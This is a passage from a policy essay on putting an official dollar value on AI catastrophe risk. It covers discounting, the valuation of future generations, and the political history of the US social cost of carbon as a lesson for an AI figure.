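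Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* describes how believing in a higher risk of extinction weakens the case for preventing it. They compare a selfish person with a family that cares equally about every generation. The selfish person discounts the future for the chance of their own death as well as for extinction, while the family, if its births keep pace with its deaths, discounts only for extinction. With a yearly death rate of 1.25 percent, if the perceived risk of extinction rises from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.3 to 2.2 percent, but the family's rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent.

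A higher yearly risk of catastrophe reduces the expected value of the future. With a constant yearly risk of M and no other discounting, the future is worth 1/M years of present wellbeing, which is 1,000 years if M is 0.1 percent and 100 years if M is 1 percent. Removing a separate, one-time 1 percent risk therefore saves the equivalent of ten years in the safer world but only one year in the more dangerous world.

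Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a measure will lower the underlying risk itself. This exception matters because permanently cutting the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would double the expected future from 100 years to 200. That gain is a hundred times the gain from removing a one-time 1 percent risk in the same world.

The paradox also depends on the danger lasting forever. If AI instead creates a 1 percent yearly risk for 30 years, and the risk then drops to 0.01 percent because people have learned to control the technology, the expected future is about 7,400 years. Removing the danger for one of the 30 years is then worth about 75 years of present wellbeing. An analyst who put today's risk into a constant discount rate would value the same reduction at one year. The forecast of what happens after the dangerous period matters far more here than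 the choice between a 2 and a 3 percent discount rate.

### Three ways to count people not yet born

The social cost of carbon includes discounted losses to future people, but EPA never had to value those people's existence, because its models use the same population projections with and without the extra tonne of emissions. Extinction would remove the population, so an estimate of the cost of AI extinction risk has to assign a value, even if it is zero, to lives that would never begin.

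The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two views on why extinction is bad. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist have lost nothing, so extinction is terrible only because of what it does to people alive at the time. On the total view, what matters is the sum of all wellbeing, so extinction also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. Leigh finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no moral value, and points out that parents and politicians commonly talk as if later generations mattered.

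Jones allows for both by adding a term for future generations to the value of surviving:

W_F = N_F × V_F

V_F is the value of an average future life. Jones sets it at twice the value of the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40 and has roughly half of life still ahead. N_F is the number of future people who count, relative to the present population. It is 0 in his baseline and 1 in his alternative, which raises the average best budget in his simulations from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of GDP and halves the share of simulations in which the best budget is zero, from 33 to 15 percent. (All these budgets are too high, because the model charges for only one year of a ten-year programme.)

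Jones chose the 1 for illustration, but a discount rate implies a value for N_F. If the population stays constant and people live for 80 years, one eightieth of the population is born each year. Adding up all future births, discounted at a yearly rate of ρ, gives

N_F = 1 / (80 × ρ)

At Jones's own 1 percent, N_F is 1.25. The table shows how different choices affect two results. The first is the harm from a one-in-a-million increase in the immediate risk of extinction for 8 billion people, valuing each present life at $10 million and each future life at $20 million. The second is the best yearly spending on safety in Jones's baseline case, after counting the cost of all ten years.

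| Treatment of future people | N_F | Harm from an added one-in-a-million risk | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | $80 billion | Nothing |
| Discounted at 1% (Jones) | 1.25 | $280 billion | 7% of GDP |
| Discounted at 0.2% (EPA's ρ) | 6.25 | $1.1 trillion | 22% of GDP |
| Discounted at 0.1% (Stern's ρ) | 12.5 | $2.1 trillion | 29% of GDP |
| Counted equally for 10,000 years | 125 | $20 trillion | 51% of GDP |

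From the top row to the bottom, the harm rises 250-fold and worthwhile safety spending rises from nothing to more than half of economic output. By comparison, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 2 percent for people now alive raised the price by a third.

Counting everyone equally also requires an end date, since without one the total has no limit. A growing population can cause the same problem even with some discounting. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the total value of the future is infinite if the population grows faster than the yearly risk of extinction, for example if growth is 0.5 percent a year and the risk is 0.1 percent. The value stays finite if people care about average wellbeing instead of the total. Fraas and colleagues object to a zero discount rate because it would justify virtually unlimited sacrifice by people alive today, and the bottom row of the table partly supports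 their objection.

An analyst could price a catastrophe far short of extinction without settling whether people who are never born have lost anything. If an engineered pandemic killed 80 million people, the other 99 percent of humanity would go on having children, and later generations would mostly still exist.

Fraas and colleagues suggest, in the carbon debate, publishing the damages to each generation separately, which would also be useful for extinction. An AI figure could list $80 billion for people now alive and put the value of future lives on its own line, with the assumed ρ beside it. Someone who holds a person-affecting view could use only the first line. An agency that published only the $2.1 trillion total would be asking such a person to accept a figure in which 96 percent of the harm is to people who might never exist.

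## What the official carbon figure's history shows

President Trump withdrew the US government's carbon figure in 2017 and again in 2025. An official figure for AI risk would rest on weaker evidence, and the companies paying charges based on it would have at least as much reason to fight it. Anyone who proposes one needs to explain why it would last.

### From a court ruling to $190

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel-economy standards for light trucks. It put dollar values on several effects of burning less fuel, but not on the cut in carbon dioxide, because published estimates of its value varied widely. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in a ruling first issued in 2007 and revised in 2008. The judges accepted that the estimates varied, but said the value was "certainly not zero", which was the value the agency had in effect used.

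The ruling didn't specify a value. In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to produce a single set of estimates for all agencies. The group's first central value, published in 2010, was $21 for a tonne emitted that year. In 2013 the group moved to newer versions of DICE, FUND and PAGE but kept the same discount rates, and the value rose to $33. It then asked the National Academies for advice. Their 2017 report recommended the four modules that EPA later used, and an update about every five years.

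Two months after that report, Trump disbanded the group. EPA kept similar models but counted only damage inside the United States and discounted it at 3 and 7 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2019 rule on power plants used values of $1 to $8 a tonne, and the lower estimates contributed to several rules that repealed or revised earlier ones. In 2020 a federal court in California found the domestic-only approach arbitrary.

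President Biden revived the group in 2021, and it reissued its old estimates, adjusted for inflation, with a central value of $51 for a tonne emitted in 2020. That value was meant to be temporary, but EPA didn't finalise its $190 figure until December 2023. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew every estimate based on its work.

| Year | Value per tonne | Damage counted | Discount rate | Main reason for the change |
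|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | Worldwide | 3% | First estimate |
| 2013 | $33 | Worldwide | 3% | Newer versions of the models |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | United States | 7% and 3% | Scope and discounting |
| 2021 | $51 | Worldwide | 3% | Return to the old method, plus inflation |
| 2023 | $190 | Worldwide | 2%, falling over time | Lower discount rate and new models |
| 2025 | None | | | Presidential order |

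(The first two values are for a tonne emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars. Those for 2021 and 2023 are for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. Part of the rise from $33 to $51 comes from inflation and the later emission date.)

### How much was science

Most of the jump from $51 to $190 came from discounting rather than scientific discovery. The 2021 estimates already gave $76 at a 2.5 percent discount rate. *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (Sarinsky and Weatherford, 2024), a guide from New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, lists EPA's unrounded values as $117 at a near-term rate of 2.5 percent and $193 at 2 percent.

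| Step | Value | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 estimate at 3% | $51 | |
| Lower the rate to 2.5% | $76 | 1.5 |
| Switch to EPA's 2023 models | $117 | 1.5 |
| Lower the rate to 2% | $193 | 1.65 |

New models account for roughly a third of the increase in proportional terms, and even that overstates their share. EPA's discount rates fall over time while the older ones were constant, so the middle step also includes some of the change in discounting.

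Changes in the science explain even less of the drop after 2017. Counting only American damage cut the figure about sevenfold, and raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent cut it about eightfold more. If officials had agreed on scope and discounting throughout, the figure might have roughly doubled from $33 in 2013 over the following decade.

There are real economic arguments about both choices, but the timing of the changes suggests that politics also played a part. Officials switched from worldwide to domestic damage in 2017, back to worldwide in 2021 and to domestic again in 2025, each time just after the presidency changed parties. No shift in economists' views coincided with these changes. The White House's general guidance on cost-benefit analysis also changed. In 2023 the budget office replaced its default discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with 2 percent for long-term effects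 and recommended global carbon estimates, but the 2025 order sent agencies back to the 2003 version.

The choice between counting global and domestic harm would change an AI figure more than it changed the carbon figure. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If an AI catastrophe killed people everywhere in proportion to population, and officials valued every life equally, counting only Americans would divide the loss by about 24. The $800 million charge on the training run in the earlier example would fall to $33 million with no new evidence about AI.

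### What the critics got right

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was among the figure's most persistent critics. Its economists reran DICE and FUND in 2013 and 2014 with a 7 percent discount rate. DICE's estimate fell by more than four fifths, and FUND's average estimate fell slightly below zero. FUND includes early benefits from mild warming, such as better crop growth and lower heating bills, and a high discount rate gives those benefits more weight than later harm. Heritage concluded that the models were too sensitive to their inputs to guide policy.

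Pindyck had made much the same point about sensitivity to the discount rate, but he was willing to begin with a carbon tax at the official value. That sensitivity is a reason for officials to justify the rate they choose, but not a reason to set the carbon value at zero. Heritage's better point was that the working group had ignored the government's own 2003 rules, which told agencies to show results at 7 percent.

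Other critics objected to the figure's global scope. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a comment on the power plant standards that EPA had not properly compared the standards' benefits with their domestic costs. Americans would pay for the standards, while most of the avoided damage would be abroad. An agency can reasonably count foreign damage, but voters should be able to see how much of the benefit is domestic.

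Sarinsky and Weatherford reply that damage abroad also affects Americans, through supply chains, disease, migration and conflict, and that a country that counts harm to others encourages them to do the same. Canada adopted EPA's estimates in 2023, which is modest evidence for the second claim, although adopting a figure is much easier than cutting emissions. They also argue that EPA had accounted for uncertainty in several ways and that an imperfect estimate is far better than none. That is right for a single decision, but it doesn't address how a government can keep an estimate that half the country's politicians reject.

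### The order to stop counting

The January 2025 order asked EPA to consider dropping the calculation altogether. In May, Clark (2025), who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. He expected "few to none" of the cases to call for a dollar estimate. Where appeals courts require agencies to quantify emissions, he said they may count the tonnes but should not put a dollar value on them, because the uncertainties are "too great".

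Clark lists eight uncertainties, including future population, economic growth, technology, the discount rate, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The last is not in serious scientific dispute. EPA simulated 10,000 futures to account for several of the others, and agencies face some of them whenever they forecast a rule's cost over twenty years.

He argues that setting a very uncertain dollar figure beside firmer ones can mislead the public and lead officials to rely on it too much. This is a good objection to publishing $190 without a range, but a poor reason for leaving the harm out, since a reader who sees a dollar total for the costs and no number for the damage is likely to be misled even more.

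The 2008 appeals court ruling that led to the official figure was never as solid a foundation as it looked. The court and Clark, writing in 2025, both observed that estimates of climate damage vary a great deal. The judges concluded that the government therefore had to choose a value, while Clark concluded that it must not. Clark notes that no Supreme Court decision he knows of requires agencies to put a dollar value on emissions. If an appeals court does require it, he tells agencies to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to apply a court's reasoning beyond the case it decided.

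### The repeals of 2026

In February 2026 EPA withdrew the legal basis for the regulations themselves. Its final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), rescinded the agency's 2009 determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA estimated that the rule would make Americans better off by as much as $1 trillion over 25 years.

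That estimate includes no climate damage. EPA's reason, according to an August instalment of Resources for the Future's series on the repeals, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, was that the extra warming from the repeal would be tiny compared with the uncertainty in temperature forecasts. EPA also left out local air pollution and counted only the first two and a half years of a vehicle's fuel savings. The institute's researchers added climate damage, modelled the effect on car buyers directly, and estimated that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. Climate damage accounts for only part of the gap between the two results, and how to count fuel savings would be worth debating even without climate change.

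EPA's reasoning about tiny effects confuses uncertainty about total warming with uncertainty about a repeal's effect on it. Suppose forecasts for 2100 range from 2 to 4 degrees of warming, and a repeal adds a thousandth of a degree in every one of them. The forecaster can be quite sure that the repeal adds warming while being very unsure how warm the world will be. The carbon calculation subtracts one model run from another, which removes most of the uncertainty the two runs share.

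A small physical effect can still be costly. US power plants emit about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which by the IPCC's estimate warms the planet by less than a thousandth of a degree. At EPA's 2023 value of $215 for a tonne emitted in 2026, those emissions cause about $300 billion in damage a year. An official who wanted to ignore AI risk could likewise dismiss every training run as too small to matter, since one run might add only a few in a million to the chance of catastrophe.

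On September 14, EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, effective November 16, and proposed to repeal the rest. *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a review by Congress's auditor, GAO, lists EPA's estimate of the savings as $160 billion in present value. An EPA fact sheet (2026) gives a figure of up to $310 billion. In 2024, EPA had valued the climate damage that the standards would prevent at $270 billion, according to *Trump EPA Analysis* (2025) by the advocacy group EDF. When EPA first proposed the repeal in June 2025, its analysis put no dollar value on that damage, as E&E News reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*.

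In its new proposal, EPA goes further than leaving out a number and argues that any harm from power plant emissions is "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted" for the Clean Air Act to cover. A company could describe the harm from an AI catastrophe in the same terms, with more justification.

A domestic-only figure probably would not have led to the same repeals, based on estimates from Resources for the Future. A November instalment of its *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the lost climate and air-quality benefits of the vehicle and power plant repeals at over $3.4 trillion, more than five times the savings. About $780 billion of that is from dirtier air, which the researchers expect to harm mostly people in the Midwest and East. If only a seventh of the climate damage falls on the United States, the domestic loss is still more than $1.1 trillion, against savings of roughly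 $700 billion. The institute helped to build EPA's 2023 figure, so a sceptic may want to discount its results somewhat, but the loss would exceed the savings even after a substantial discount.

Leaving out the health benefits as well therefore helps make the repeals look worthwhile, and EPA has begun to do that. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the agency no longer puts a dollar value on the gains from reducing ozone and fine particles. In 2024 it had valued those gains at up to $670 million for a proposed rule on new power plant turbines. EPA dropped the estimate even though researchers have studied the health effects of fine particles for decades, in very large populations, and the people harmed live in the United States. This is the clearest reason to doubt the assumption, common among supporters of an AI figure, that better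 evidence would protect it.

### Where the carbon figure survives

Outside the federal government, officials had other reasons to keep using the figure. Sarinsky and Weatherford listed several users in May 2024. Minnesota requires its utilities commission to use EPA's 2023 values, and Virginia requires its electricity regulator to consider the social cost of carbon when a company wants to build a fossil-fuel plant. New York uses it to calculate the climate benefits of nuclear power in a programme that pays reactors for emissions-free electricity. Vermont has applied it to vehicle rules, and Germany has its own version.

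These users can't easily replace the federal government. A state that adopted EPA's table can keep using it, but the table will become outdated, and few states could afford to rebuild the models. The older federal figures show how quickly that becomes a problem, since agencies were relying until 2023 on damage research from the 1990s and 2000s.

Britain's carbon value has lasted since 2009, through governments of both main parties, even though officials raised it sharply after the net-zero target. Unlike the American figure, it follows from targets set in law, so a minister who disliked the value would have to explain how else the country would meet those targets.

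### What an AI figure would need

An AI figure would start with less legal support than the carbon figure had in 2008. An agency was already writing fuel-economy rules then, and a court could order it to redo an analysis that left out a cost. As of late 2026, frontier AI bills are pending in Congress and AI companies' safety commitments are voluntary, so a court cannot send a commitment back to a company for leaving out a cost.

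The first requirement is **a legal duty to weigh the harm**. A law that lets an agency block dangerous models wouldn't necessarily create one. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, because of how Congress wrote that part of the Clean Air Act. An AI law written the same way could be very strict and still give the agency no use for a dollar figure. If Congress wants the figure used, it has to require the agency to estimate the change in catastrophe risk and count it alongside the costs.

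A statute would make the duty slower to remove, though not permanent. Trump disbanded the working group in a day, whereas repealing the power plant standards took fifteen months from proposal to final rule. Opponents can still challenge the repeal, and Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) report in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that their organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, has already sued.

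Someone also has to maintain the estimate. The interagency group existed only because presidents wanted it, and the 2025 order's complaint that the figure had no foundation in legislation was partly fair. A better model is the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created by statute in 1974 and no president can close. A similar office for AI would need access to companies' test results and incident reports, and staff who could understand them, but many of the people qualified for the job work for the companies whose charges the figure would determine.

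EPA's 2023 report went through public comment and **peer review** by an outside panel, and the reviewers were mostly impressed. The economist Maureen Cropper called it "a huge advance". Their approval made the figure easier to defend in court and among economists, but it didn't keep the figure in use after the election. For AI, reviewers could check the arithmetic, the value placed on lives and the discounting, but they would have nothing to check the probability of catastrophe against. A hostile official would only need a few qualified people who thought that probability far too high, and such people would be easy to find.

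The National Academies' five-year update cycle would be too slow for AI, which can pass a test years before forecasters expect it to. But frequent revisions would give each administration more chances to move the figure in the direction it preferred. A law could avoid this problem by setting part of the formula in advance. It could adopt the forecasters' estimates from after the Active Site trial, which link the share of novices who succeed with AI's help to the yearly chance of an outbreak. If an outbreak caused a $1 trillion loss, a rise in that share from 5 to 25 percent would raise the expected harm from $3 billion to $7 billion a year. The office could then repeat the trial every year and update the figure without arguing again about what the result means. This would work only for risks that someone can test, and the figure would still depend on the forecasters' judgment of how novices'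 success relates to the chance of an outbreak.

Finally, officials need decisions in which to use the figure, and the carbon figure had many. Agencies applied it to furnaces, offshore oil leases and grants for transport projects, and the Postal Service used it when it reviewed its choice of new mail trucks. In each case an analyst could estimate the tonnes of emissions and multiply them by the figure. Officials might first use an AI figure in choices the government already makes, such as which safety research to fund or what security to demand from companies that sell it AI models. Those decisions don't require a new tax, and mistakes in them are easy enough to correct.

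An AI figure might not have to last as long as a carbon figure to be useful. The owner of a new gas plant expects to run it for decades, so a carbon value that swings between $1 and $190 with each election is little help in deciding whether to build. A training run takes months, so a charge that companies expected to last one presidential term could still influence most of the runs they planned during it.

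A gap in the use of an official figure can do more lasting harm with AI risk than with carbon. If a government stops counting carbon for four years, the extra emissions cause damage, but a later government can make up for part of it with deeper cuts. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model during a four-year gap in counting AI risk, a later government can't recall them by restoring the figure.
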